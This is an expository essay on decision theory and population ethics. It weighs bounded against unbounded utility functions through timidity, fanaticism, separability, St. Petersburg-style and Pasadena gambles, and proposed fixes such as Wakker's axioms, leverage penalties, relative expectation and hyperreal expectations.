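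An agent with a bounded utility function is timid. Suppose her utility is v/(v + k), where v is years of happy life and k is 100. She accepts five trades and stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. If k is a trillion, she accepts fifteen and stops with a 98.5% chance of a thousand trillion years. Most people would think she has done better than someone who makes all 50,000 trades. But once she has stopped, she will refuse a further 0.1% cut in her chances, however many years she is offered in return.

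She can explain that the life on her ticket is already almost as good as a life can be. This explanation is less convincing when the prize is unlikely to begin with. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle that has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to redesign the machine to save 10,000, with a 1% chance of a fault that would reduce the number saved to 999. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs, and so on. Each redesign multiplies the main prize by ten in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one fewer person. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody.

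A timid agent who thinks no prize could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% must refuse one of these redesigns. If her utility is bounded, she refuses when the main prize is so large that multiplying it by ten adds less utility than she expects to lose from one extra death in the rare fault. Her refusal is consistent, but it conflicts with the idea that every life matters equally.

An agent can be averse to risk without having bounded utility. Square root and logarithmic utility functions both produce risk aversion, and neither has an upper limit. A bound requires extreme caution about very good outcomes, even when the probabilities are moderate. For example, suppose a coin toss gives someone ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of ten billion happy years is close enough to the upper limit, she should refuse to swap this for a toss that gives 10^80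 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

Even a bounded utility function can favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that the past was as happy as the present but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. Suppose a world of total value v has utility v/(v + k), where k is a positive constant, and that v is 999k if the historians are right and k if they are wrong. A small benefit then adds 250,000 times as much utility if they are wrong. If the probability of a conspiracy is one in 10,000, helping one person only if there was a conspiracy is about as good as giving the same help to 25 people only if there wasn't.

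### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism also has serious problems. An agent with unbounded utilities has to prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results, as the last section showed. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory that respects transitivity and a basic dominance principle has the same problem, whether or not it uses expected utility.

A fanatic also seems bound to become obsessed with infinite goods. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous but finite lifespan is better than a hundred sure years, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever must be better too. The same argument works for any probability above zero and any finite number of years. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that can either build a utopia or look for a way to achieve an infinite good, though it believes achieving one is almost certainly impossible. A civilization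 of fanatics would probably put nearly all its resources into the search and continue until it was completely certain of failing.

Yet it may be hard to avoid fanaticism even for someone who thinks it is probably false. Suppose she is unsure which moral theory is right and uses expected utility to handle this uncertainty too. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, her utility function is then a weighted sum of the utility functions of the theories she takes seriously. If one of those functions has no upper limit and the other theories at least agree that more is better, the sum has no upper limit either, so even a slight belief in an unbounded theory makes her a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas think this could equally be an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

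Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Someone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. She must also either rank some pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. And her choices must depend on remote events she can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. We can turn this last objection into a proof.

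### A distant planet

Separability is the principle that people and places a choice cannot affect should not change which option is better. Beckstead and Thomas use it against timidity. We can picture their example as a draw from an urn, in which a red ball is unlikely and a blue ball is more than a trillion times less likely still. If the ball is red, n happy people will exist in another galaxy, whatever we do. We can either create n happy people here if the ball is blue, or create a trillion times as many here if it is red. The second option is obviously better, since it creates more people with a far higher probability. But if we count the other galaxy, the first option gives n people on red or blue, while the second gives over a trillion times n on red alone. For some values of n and the probabilities, a timid agent doesn't prefer the second option, because she won't accept even a slight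 drop in probability for the larger number.

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) proves fanaticism more directly, using stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. According to the principle of stochastic dominance, the dominating gamble is better. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, even among philosophers who reject expected utility.

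Kosonen's proof uses an example involving Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light-years away. Suppose that only the total number of happy lives matters. On Earth, we can choose Safe, which creates one happy life for certain, or Risky, which has a 10% chance of creating eleven and otherwise creates none. We can't affect Kepler-186f, but the number of happy lives there depends on the same random event as Risky. That event has eleven possible outcomes, one with a probability of 10% and ten with a probability of 9% each.

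| | 10% | 9% | 9% | ... | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 |
| Risky | 11 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |
| Kepler-186f | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 10 |
| Safe plus Kepler-186f | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 11 |
| Risky plus Kepler-186f | 11 | 1 | 2 | ... | 10 |

Both combinations give every total from 2 to 10 with a probability of 9%. Safe gives a 10% chance of a total of 1 and a 9% chance of a total of 11, while Risky swaps these two probabilities. Choosing Risky therefore moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so Risky plus Kepler-186f stochastically dominates Safe plus Kepler-186f. By separability, we can ignore the planet, so Risky is better than Safe.

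A 10% chance of eleven lives is hardly fanatical, but we can extend the proof to smaller chances by adding more cases. For a one-in-a-million chance, we need a million other cases, each slightly less probable than that, and Risky has to offer 1,000,001 lives. For a larger sure good, we multiply every number in the table by the same amount. So for any sure number of happy lives and any probability, the gamble is better if it offers enough happy lives. The proof doesn't assume that anyone maximizes expected utility, but its conclusion also follows from maximizing the expected number of happy lives.

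### Why a bound makes distant people matter

A bounded function of the total number of happy lives must therefore violate separability. Anyone who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility always rises with the number of lives, obeys stochastic dominance. So with the right gamble on Kepler-186f, she prefers Risky, however small its chance of success. But if her utility is bounded and the chance is small enough, she prefers Safe when she considers Earth alone, because no prize could make up for the risk. This violates separability because her choice on Earth depends on what might happen on a planet 500 light-years away.

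For most bounded functions, the problem arises even when we know exactly what is happening elsewhere. Take the function v/(v + k) again, with k equal to one billion, and suppose we can either create a billion happy lives for certain or take a 60% chance of creating three billion. If there is nobody else, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.45. If a hundred billion happy people lived in the distant past, the certain option has an expected utility of about 0.99020 and the gamble about 0.99027. Those past people make the gamble the better option, although our choice makes no difference to any of them.

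A bound on utility can also make an urgent task look trivial. Beckstead and Thomas consider the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, utility is already close to its upper limit, so greatly improving all these people's lives would add almost nothing. They think nobody could plausibly claim that the improvement matters so little.

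Russell describes a bounded function that avoids the problem when we know the background. It assigns −1 to no happy lives, −½ to one, −¼ to two and so on. Each extra happy person elsewhere halves every utility, so the order of the options never changes. But if we count unhappy lives as negative numbers, the function has to assign them −2, −4, −8 and so on, with no lower limit. An agent who follows it is a fanatic about bad outcomes. Russell also proves a more general result. If known background facts make no difference, and we accept stochastic dominance, Savage's sure-thing principle for finitely many cases and a few assumptions about how outcomes compare, we must be fanatics about good outcomes or about bad ones.

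One way to keep both a bound and separability is to give each region its own bounded utility function and add the results. The distant region then contributes the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so it can't affect the choice. But then it matters where happy lives are located, as well as how many there are. Once a galaxy's utility is close to its bound, no further improvement there could make up for a large loss in another galaxy.

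### Gambles that pay one life less

Russell doesn't think the argument from separability succeeds. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability contradicts stochastic dominance when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. This follows from a result about equivalent gambles that Seidenfeld and his colleagues discovered and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell applied to populations in 2021.

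We need two versions of the St. Petersburg gamble, both with happy lives as prizes. The full version has the standard prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The reduced version has the same probabilities but creates one fewer life in each outcome, so its prizes are 1, 3, 7 and so on. The full version is better by stochastic dominance.

Now we compare two full gambles, one on Earth and one on Kepler-186f, with two reduced gambles in the same places. We toss a dime until it lands heads and a penny once. Both full gambles depend only on the dime. If the penny lands heads, the reduced gamble on Earth gives 1 life, and the one on Kepler-186f gives one life fewer than twice the result of a full gamble. If the penny lands tails, the two planets swap results. As in the earlier example with two coins, each gamble keeps its usual probabilities.

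| Penny | First heads on dime | Full gambles, Earth + Kepler | Reduced gambles, Earth + Kepler | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Toss 1 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| Heads | Toss 2 | 4 + 4 | 1 + 7 | 8 |
| Heads | Toss 3 | 8 + 8 | 1 + 15 | 16 |
| Tails | Toss 1 | 2 + 2 | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| Tails | Toss 2 | 4 + 4 | 7 + 1 | 8 |
| Tails | Toss 3 | 8 + 8 | 15 + 1 | 16 |

Replacing the full gamble on Earth with a reduced one makes things worse, because separability makes the gamble on Kepler-186f irrelevant to the comparison. Replacing the full gamble on Kepler-186f as well makes things worse again, because the gamble on Earth is now irrelevant. The two reduced gambles are therefore worse than the two full ones. But however the coins land, both pairs create the same number of happy lives, so they are equally good.

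One could avoid the problem by giving up stochastic dominance, but Russell finds this much harder to accept. It would mean either that one gamble can be certain to turn out better than another without being better, or that it matters morally which coins decide the outcome even when the probabilities are the same. One could also deny that only the number of lives matters, as in the theory with a separate bound for each galaxy. But that theory is incompatible with fanaticism, so it doesn't help someone who wants unbounded utility.

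So those who want only the total to matter must give up full separability whether or not their utilities are bounded. They must sometimes let a gamble in a distant galaxy affect their choices on Earth, the same implication they found so strange in bounded utility.

### What is left of the argument

The contradiction requires gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, but the proof of fanaticism does not. The table with Safe and Risky has only eleven cases, and the one-in-a-million version also has finitely many. We can therefore limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell agrees that this limited principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and that together they still imply fanaticism, given that only the total matters. Someone who maximizes the expected number of happy lives obeys both principles for gambles with finitely many outcomes, because the distant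 planet adds the same finite amount to each option's expectation.

Russell doubts that we have a good reason to accept only the limited principle. We believed in separability because it seemed that anything the same under both options should be irrelevant. That reason has nothing to do with the number of possible outcomes, so if it fails for infinitely many, we should trust it less for eleven outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas partly answer this by saying that they could perhaps accept modest violations of separability, but object to timidity because its violations are so dramatic. In their urn example, a timid agent may fail to prefer creating a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability.

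Another suggestion is to apply separability only when the gambles we can choose are statistically independent of what happens far away. The paired St. Petersburg gambles depend on the same dime, so this restricted principle doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to the table with Safe and Risky either, but Kosonen explains that the restricted principle and stochastic dominance together still imply fanaticism. The proof needs a different distant gamble, with infinitely many outcomes that range from extremely bad to extremely good. Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that his case for fanaticism survives Russell's and Goodsell's objections.

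Wilkinson's original argument used an independent background differently. We know little about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, and with enough uncertainty of this kind, a risky option can stochastically dominate a safe one. Someone who rejects fanaticism may then have to choose the risky option, even though she knows that learning the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it was, would make her stop preferring it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. But Russell points out that fanatics have the same problem with St. Petersburg gambles, which they stop preferring once they learn the result, whatever it is. An agent with bounded utilities who judges options by the total value, including the background, avoids this problem, because at least one possible discovery would leave her preference unchanged.

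The argument from separability is therefore strongest for someone who thinks we should judge principles by how they handle finitely many outcomes. In those cases, an agent can ignore distant planets if her utilities are unbounded, but not if she puts a bound on the total. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks a principle of rational choice should hold without exception, since she has to reject full separability anyway if only the total matters. She may then prefer a bound, which lets her keep stochastic dominance and avoid giving something up to avoid information, even though her choices on Earth will sometimes depend on Kepler-186f.

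## Keeping unbounded utility by limiting which gambles count

All the contradictions that arise from unbounded utility involve gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can therefore refuse to rank those gambles. On this view, Savage's mistake was to require the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

### Gambles with a finite expectation

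The usual restriction admits a gamble only if its gains, weighted by their probabilities, add up to a finite number and its losses do too. The St. Petersburg gamble fails because of its gains, and a gamble with Cauchy tails in utility fails because of both its gains and its losses. A gamble can pass even if its prizes have no upper limit. For example, if the St. Petersburg prizes have utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8, 16, the expected utility is 2.

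Gambles in this set stay in it after ordinary mixing and learning. A 90% chance of a gamble worth 10 units and a 10% chance of one worth 1,000 has an expected utility of 109, and any other finite mixture of gambles in the set also has a finite expectation. Suppose a gamble has no losses and an expected utility of 50, and the agent learns that an event with a probability of one in a thousand has happened. The new expectation is the event's contribution to the old one divided by the event's probability. That contribution was at most 50, so the new expectation is at most 50,000. The same reasoning works for any event with a probability above zero.

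An infinite mixture of admissible gambles, however, can have infinite expected utility. Sure prizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on units are each admissible, but mixing them with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on gives the St. Petersburg gamble. We can build such a mixture for any utility function with no upper limit, so if the set of admissible gambles contains every infinite mixture of its members, their expected utilities can all be finite only if utility is bounded.

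This matters because anyone who is unsure which of infinitely many hypotheses is true faces an infinite mixture. Suppose someone's utility is proportional to a quantity that she knows is normally distributed with mean 0, but she doesn't know its standard deviation. Her expected utility is finite for each possible standard deviation. But if she thinks the standard deviation is 1/|Z|, where Z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mixture is a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. So even when every hypothesis gives a finite expectation, whether the mixture has one depends on how she spreads probability over the hypotheses.

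### Savage's axioms with fewer gambles

Fishburn proved that Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded, then presented axioms that do not in *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975). He took probabilities as given and considered any set of gambles that contains all its finite mixtures. An agent obeys his axioms exactly when she maximizes expected utility and every gamble in the set has a finite expected utility. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) stayed closer to Savage's approach but did not require the agent to be able to rank every pair of options. Wakker thought that her paper left several problems open, including how to handle utility with neither an upper nor a lower limit.

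Wakker's own theorem covers that case. His agent must rank all gambles with finitely many outcomes. She may also rank others, as long as the gambles she ranks include enough capped versions of each one. Capping a gamble means choosing an outcome and replacing every better one with it. Wakker keeps all seven of Savage's axioms in some form, though he requires several only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. His version of P7 is stronger than Savage's on the smaller set of gambles, but the two are equivalent on Savage's full set.

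He then adds two conditions. The first is that every gamble in the set is exactly as good as some gamble with finitely many outcomes. This excludes the St. Petersburg gamble, which is better than every gamble with finitely many outcomes.

The second condition is truncation-continuity. Suppose the agent compares a gamble with one that has finitely many outcomes. If she prefers the first gamble, she must still prefer it after we cap its best results at some sufficiently high level. If she prefers the second, she must still prefer it after we raise the first gamble's worst results to some sufficiently low floor.

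This condition excludes a gamble with Cauchy tails from the set. Suppose the set included such a gamble, and the agent considered it exactly as good as 0 units for certain. She would then prefer it to a certain loss of 1 unit, so by truncation-continuity she would also prefer some capped version to that loss. But the capped version has a finite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, which makes it worse than any certain loss and contradicts that preference.

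Wakker proved that anyone who meets all these conditions acts as if she gave each event a probability and each outcome a utility, and maximized expected utility, which is always finite. Her utilities may be unbounded, and her gambles may follow a normal distribution or any other distribution with finite expected utility. Most writers had attributed the bound to Savage's sixth and seventh axioms, but Wakker's agent satisfies both. He instead attributed it to the requirement to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. He agreed with Aumann, who also argued for a bound, that this completeness requirement is the most questionable condition in decision theory, and he knew of no sensible way to rank all the gambles with infinite or undefined expectations.

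So someone who finds P7 compelling can still have unbounded utilities. But the restriction doesn't remove every objection to them. McGee's bets have finitely many outcomes and finite expectations, so Wakker's agent accepts each of them. She is still a fanatic if her utility has no upper limit, because fanaticism arises even with gambles that have only two outcomes.

Without truncation-continuity, an option can be worth more than its expected utility. Cassese considers an agent who gives a finite worth to every option in a limited set, and who values one combination of options at least as much as another if it does at least as well in every state. He proves, rather than assumes, that every option must then have a finite expected utility. But an option's worth may also include a second part, which he calls a bubble and which depends only on the option's most extreme results. For example, the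 agent could value a normally distributed gamble with a mean of 10 units at 12. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found the same freedom in Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability, and observed that such preferences don't depend on probability and utility alone. Truncation-continuity rules out this bubble because no capped version of the gamble is worth more than 10.

### Letting in some infinite gambles

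Richard Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms more generously. He compares utility with the area under a curve. Mathematicians define area for simple curves first, then extend the definition to limits of simple curves. They accept that some curves have no area, and don't conclude from this that there must be a largest number. Kennaway likewise starts with gambles that have finitely many outcomes and adds others as limits of these. The gamble that pays 1, 2, 3 and so on has an expected utility of 2, and the St. Petersburg gamble has infinite utility. He excludes the version in which every other prize is a loss, which corresponds to a curve with no area.

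Infinite utilities bring back the problem that Christiano found unsatisfying, since the agent is indifferent to receiving an extra unit in every case. Kennaway also admits that Savage's sure-thing principle fails here. Suppose a coin toss gives someone a St. Petersburg gamble on heads, and she can choose to get either a house or nothing on tails. She should obviously choose the house, but both options have infinite utility. Wakker's theory avoids this by excluding the St. Petersburg gamble. It also has firmer mathematical support, since Kennaway reports in *Utility need not be bounded* that a couple of journals rejected his paper.

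Another system, by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, limits the agent to gambles that are already part of the world she faces. Nobody can create new ones by assigning outcomes to states. Every prospect then has a finite utility, but utilities need not have an upper or lower limit.

One of Kennaway's readers said his approach was like claiming that a voting system meets all of Arrow's conditions for fairness after excluding the elections in which it would break one. Some people think there is a small chance of facing an excluded gamble, and they have preferences about it. Kennaway replied that such gambles are outside the scope of the theory, and that one can raise "what if" questions against any theory. He also pointed out that he excludes less than Savage, whose axioms don't even allow a gamble that pays 1, 2, 3 and so on in units of utility.

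He is right about Savage, but his comparison leaves out which gambles each agent can evaluate. An agent with bounded utilities can evaluate any gamble described in money, lives or years of life, but an agent whose utility is the number of lives saved can't evaluate a well-defined gamble that saves 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Any positive chance of such a gamble makes an expectation infinite, so she must give it probability zero to keep her ordinary choices inside Wakker's set.

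### Which utility functions are safe

How much the restriction excludes depends on the utility function. Arrow and another economist, T. M. Ryan, settled an important case in a 1974 exchange. Suppose value can't fall below zero and utility is a concave function of value, meaning each extra unit of value adds no more utility than the one before. If utility is also finite at every level of value, including zero, then expected utility is finite whenever the mean value is finite, because a concave function never rises above a line tangent to it. For example, the square root of v is never more than (v + 1)/2, so if the mean of v is 99, the expected square root can't be more than 50.

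Someone who values every life saved equally also meets these conditions, because a linear utility function is concave. For her, the restriction requires only that the number of lives saved has a finite mean.

The logarithm of wealth is not covered, because it is not finite at zero. Suppose a man will end up with 1/100 of a dollar with probability ½, 1/10,000 with probability ¼, 1/10^8 with probability ⅛, and so on. His mean wealth is less than a cent. With logarithms to base 10, the utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on, so each outcome adds −1 to his expected utility, which is therefore minus infinity.

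The result can also fail if losses have no limit. Suppose a gain of x has utility x, a loss of x has utility −x − x², and a gamble loses 1.5^n units of value with probability 1/2^n. The average loss is 3, but the average of the squared losses is infinite, so expected utility is again minus infinity. Someone who is averse to risk at every level of gain and loss can't avoid this problem by adopting a bounded function, because a utility function that always rises with value and is concave everywhere must fall without limit as losses grow. A bounded function would make her seek risk over some range of losses.

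The tails of a normal distribution never reach zero, so outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad, but every outcome is finite, and extreme ones are rare enough that the mean is finite too. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, values above zero contribute about 0.4 to the average and values below zero contribute about −0.4. Values above 5 contribute only about 0.0000015. If utility is proportional to value, expected utility is therefore proportional to the mean, μ, however large the standard deviation, σ. Utility functions that rise faster than a straight line need more than a finite mean to guarantee that expected utility is finite.

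Now suppose utility is e^(aX), where X follows this normal distribution and a is a positive number. If we multiply the bell curve by the exponential, we get another bell curve of the same width, centred aσ² higher and rescaled. The area under it is the expected utility:

E[e^(aX)] = e^(aμ + a²σ²/2)

This is finite for any a and any σ, so normal tails are thin enough for exponential utility.

The formula also applies when someone counts lives equally but is unsure of the future population's order of magnitude. Suppose the logarithm of that population is normally distributed, with a median population of a trillion, and each standard deviation multiplies the population by a thousand. The expected population is finite, at about 2 × 10^22, which is more than 20 billion times the median. But half of this expectation comes from populations above about 5 × 10^32, which have a combined probability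 of only about one in 400 billion.

If utility grows like e^(cX²), with c positive, even a normal distribution may not keep expected utility finite. If X has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expectation of e^(cX²) is 1/√(1 − 2cσ²) when c is less than 1/(2σ²), and infinite otherwise. With a standard deviation of 1, it is infinite once c reaches 0.5.

| c | Expected value of e^(cX²) |
|---|---|
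| 0.1 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 2.24 |
| 0.49 | 7.07 |
| 0.4999 | 70.7 |
| 0.5 or more | infinite |

At c = 0.5, the function grows exactly as fast as the bell curve falls, so every interval of the same length contributes the same amount to the expectation. (These figures count gains and losses alike, but a function that grows this way only for gains has the same limit.) The limit depends on σ, so a small change in someone's uncertainty can remove a gamble from the set. If c is 0.4, the expectation is finite when σ is 1 and infinite when σ is 1.12.

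### Making large stakes improbable by rule

If someone's beliefs imply that her options have infinite expected utility, a theory that excludes such options gives her no advice. One response is to give claims about enormous stakes a low prior probability. Under a leverage penalty, if a claim implies that her choice will affect N people, she divides the probability she would otherwise give it by N.

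Suppose a stranger offers to save a thousand lives if she pays him five dollars, and without the penalty she would give his claim a probability of one in a million. The penalty reduces this probability to one in a billion. If he promises to save a trillion lives instead, the penalty reduces it to one in 10^18. In both cases, the expected number of lives saved is one millionth, so he can't persuade her by naming a larger number.

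The penalty has a justification besides convenience. If one person's choice decides the fate of a trillion others, only about one person in a trillion is in that position. Someone who doesn't know her own position should think it very unlikely that she is that person.

The penalty keeps the expected number of people affected finite because it reduces probabilities that already add up to no more than 1. If a claim about N people would otherwise have probability q, the penalty lowers that to q/N. The claim then contributes (q/N) × N = q to the expected number affected, so the contributions of separate claims add up to no more than 1. Making probability inversely proportional to the number affected isn't enough by itself. In the St. Petersburg gamble, a prize of 2^n has probability 1/2^n, and the expected value is still infinite. If utility grows with the square of the number of people, the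 same claim contributes qN and the total can again be infinite, so faster-growing utility functions need stronger penalties.

The penalty also makes some facts almost impossible to learn. Suppose someone's choice will affect 10^100 future people, and she finds evidence that is 10^20 times more likely if this is true than if it is false. Her probability was at most 10^−100, so it rises to at most about 10^−80. She would still disbelieve the claim despite evidence strong enough to settle almost any ordinary question.

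The penalty also doesn't deal with all enormous stakes. A huge universe might contain 10^100 people who face ordinary choices like hers and make them for the same reasons. If she cares about all of them and treats her decision as a guide to theirs, even her choice of lunch has enormous stakes, although she has no special influence. She would need a further reason to think huge universes are improbable. A general preference for simple hypotheses doesn't provide one, because even a number as large as 10^(10^100) has a very short description.

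### The cost in beliefs

Savage's axioms require an agent's probabilities to be coherent, but otherwise place few limits on what she may believe. Someone who accepts unbounded utilities but only finite expectations must add either that beliefs with very heavy tails are irrational, or that the theory of rational choice doesn't apply to people who have them.

Calling such beliefs irrational seems odd, because whether they give an infinite expected utility depends on what a person cares about. Suppose two people agree that the value at stake exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, for every x above 1. The mean value is then 3. The first person's utility equals the value, so her expected utility is also 3. The second person's utility is the square of the value, which makes his expected utility infinite. They have the same evidence and the same beliefs, so it is hard to see how only his beliefs could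 be irrational.

A defender can instead say that the theory does not cover the second person, and claim that our evidence makes extreme outcomes improbable enough for it to cover people with more ordinary utility functions. That may be true, but the case for unbounded utility then depends on an empirical claim.

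## Keeping unbounded utility and changing the rule of choice

Someone who ranks only gambles with finite expected utility has no guidance when her beliefs give an option an infinite or undefined expected utility. She could instead keep her unbounded utilities and rank such gambles too, using a broader rule that maximizes expected utility when it is finite and also covers gambles for which it is infinite or undefined.

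The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson showed why someone might need a wider rule even for small decisions. In their example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If she thinks there is even a minuscule chance that either dinner will lead to a gamble with no expected utility, neither dinner has an expected utility, so she can't use expected utility to choose. A wider rule might let her choose without giving every such gamble a probability of exactly zero.

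### Comparing options state by state

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options directly instead of calculating the expected utility of each. For each state, we subtract the second option's utility from the first's and multiply the difference by the state's probability. The sum of these products is the first option's relative expectation, and the first option is better if that sum is greater than zero.

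Colyvan's example is the Petrograd gamble, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg gamble.

| First heads | Probability | Petrograd | St. Petersburg | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | ½ | 3 | 2 | ½ |
| Toss 2 | ¼ | 5 | 4 | ¼ |
| Toss 3 | ⅛ | 9 | 8 | ⅛ |
| and so on | | | | |

The last column adds up to 1, so Petrograd is better by one unit, although both gambles have infinite expected utility. The method also works when neither option is sure to turn out better. If we change Petrograd so that it pays one unit less than St. Petersburg when the first heads is on toss 100, its relative expectation is still almost exactly 1.

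The same subtraction can settle the choice of dinner. If the strange gamble would follow either meal in the same states and with the same results, it cancels out. A heavy-tailed quantity can also cancel. If one option adds 10 units to a quantity with Cauchy tails and another adds 5 units to the same quantity, neither option has an expected value, but the first is better by 5 units.

Comparing gambles by relative expectation only works if their infinite parts match. Martin Peterson described two gambles that each pay the usual St. Petersburg prizes and may also give the player a free ticket for another St. Petersburg gamble. In the Leningrad gamble, she gets the ticket if the first heads is on toss 3. In the Leningradskij gamble, she gets it if the first heads is on toss 2. Leningradskij is clearly better, because it gives her a ¼ chance of the ticket instead of ⅛. But it is infinitely better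 if the first heads is on toss 2 and infinitely worse if it is on toss 3, so the relative expectation is undefined.

Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that relative expectation also depends on which coins decide the gambles. If a penny decides Petrograd and a dime decides St. Petersburg, the differences are infinite in both directions and the method gives no answer. Meacham therefore arranges each gamble's results from worst to best before subtracting. We compare the worst half of one gamble with the worst half of the other, then the next quarter with the next quarter, and so on. Petrograd is then better by one unit whichever coins we use. His theory also satisfies stochastic dominance and treats two gambles alike if they give the same utilities with the same probabilities.

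However, it forbids some bets that look fair. Suppose someone can agree in advance to toss a coin for double or nothing once she has won her St. Petersburg prize. The bet is fair whatever prize she wins. But agreeing to it turns her ½ chance of 2 units into a ½ chance of nothing, and every other prize keeps its old probability. For example, her chance of 4 units is still ¼, because she now gets 4 by doubling 2. By stochastic dominance, she should refuse. Meacham accepts this and concludes that a principle can hold for finitely many fair bets and fail for infinitely many.

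His theory also gives up completeness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone receives a St. Petersburg prize or has to pay one. Meacham's theory doesn't rank this gamble against doing nothing, and it still doesn't if we add one unit to every result. Yet the gamble is better with the extra unit than without it, so two options that an agent doesn't rank need not be equally good. Meacham therefore escapes the contradiction that Seidenfeld and his colleagues found for gambles with equal probabilities, because their proof assumes that someone with no preference between A and B and none between B and C has none between A and C.

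### The Pasadena gamble

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a harder case in 2004. We toss a coin until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility, and if n is even, she loses 2^n/n. The first toss contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the expectation, the second contributes ¼ × (−2) = −½, and the third contributes ⅛ × 8/3 = ⅓. In this order, the sum is

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ... = ln 2, or about 0.69.

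But the order is not part of the gamble. Nover and Hájek imagine that someone has written the payoff for each toss on a separate card, drops the cards, and picks them up in a different order. The cards still describe the same gamble, but the sum can change. If we take one gain and then two losses each time, we get

(1 − ½ − ¼) + (⅓ − 1/6 − 1/8) + ... = (½ − ¼) + (1/6 − 1/8) + ... = ½ × (1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ...)

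This is half the original total, even though the numbers are the same. We can reach any other total too, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. To reach 100, we add gains until we pass 100, then losses until we fall below it, and keep alternating. The terms shrink toward zero, so the sum converges to 100. An ordinary expectation must not depend on the order of the terms, so the Pasadena gamble doesn't have one.

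Kenny Easwaran found a reason to prefer ln 2. If someone plays the gamble a large enough number of times, her average result per play will almost certainly be very close to ln 2. Easwaran called ln 2 the gamble's weak expectation and thought it was the fair price, so that someone should pay half a unit to play but not a whole unit. The expectation is "weak" because she has to fix the number of plays in advance. If she can stop whenever she likes, she can almost certainly make as much profit as she wants, whatever the price per play.

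Some gambles don't have even a weak expectation. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo gamble, the nth possible result is n + 1 units, with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and the results alternate between gains and losses. Each result contributes the same amount to the expected-utility sum as the corresponding result in the Pasadena gamble. But the chance of a gain or loss of at least N units shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, as it does in the Cauchy distribution, so the average over repeated plays does not converge.

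Easwaran later suggested ignoring all results beyond N units in either direction, calculating the expectation of what remains, and letting N grow. This gives ln 2 for both Pasadena and Arroyo, and it values a gamble with a Cauchy distribution at the distribution's centre. Because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, Easwaran accepts a value only if adding one unit to every result adds one unit to the value. A gamble in which a coin toss decides whether someone receives or pays a St. Petersburg prize fails this condition. The calculation gives 0 for the original gamble, but when one unit is added to every result, it keeps moving between about 1 and about ½ as N grows.

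This method can handle very heavy tails, but it is harder to justify than weak expectation. Someone who plays a Cauchy gamble a million times can't expect her average to be near the centre. Meacham reports that Easwaran himself remained agnostic about the proposal because he lacked a principled argument for it.

### Infinite numbers that obey arithmetic

We could also accept that some expectations are infinite and represent them with hyperreal numbers. With the ordinary infinity symbol, half of infinity is still infinity, so a 50% chance of a St. Petersburg ticket is as good as the ticket itself. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones that obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so half of an infinitely large hyperreal is smaller than the whole.

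In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses hyperreals as expectations. We can think of each hyperreal as an endless list of ordinary numbers. One list is greater than another if it is greater at every position from some point on. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on is an infinite number called ω. To value a gamble, Ord adds up the contributions of all its prizes of up to 1 unit, then up to 2 units, then up to 3, and lists the running totals. For the St. Petersburg gamble, the list is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on. This number, which we can call L, is the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down.

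A chance p of a St. Petersburg ticket is then worth pL. Leningradskij is better than Leningrad by about L/8, a comparison that wasn't possible with relative expectation. Infinite prizes can also differ in value from infinite gambles. L is so much smaller than ω that any ordinary chance of a prize worth ω, however small, is better than a St. Petersburg ticket.

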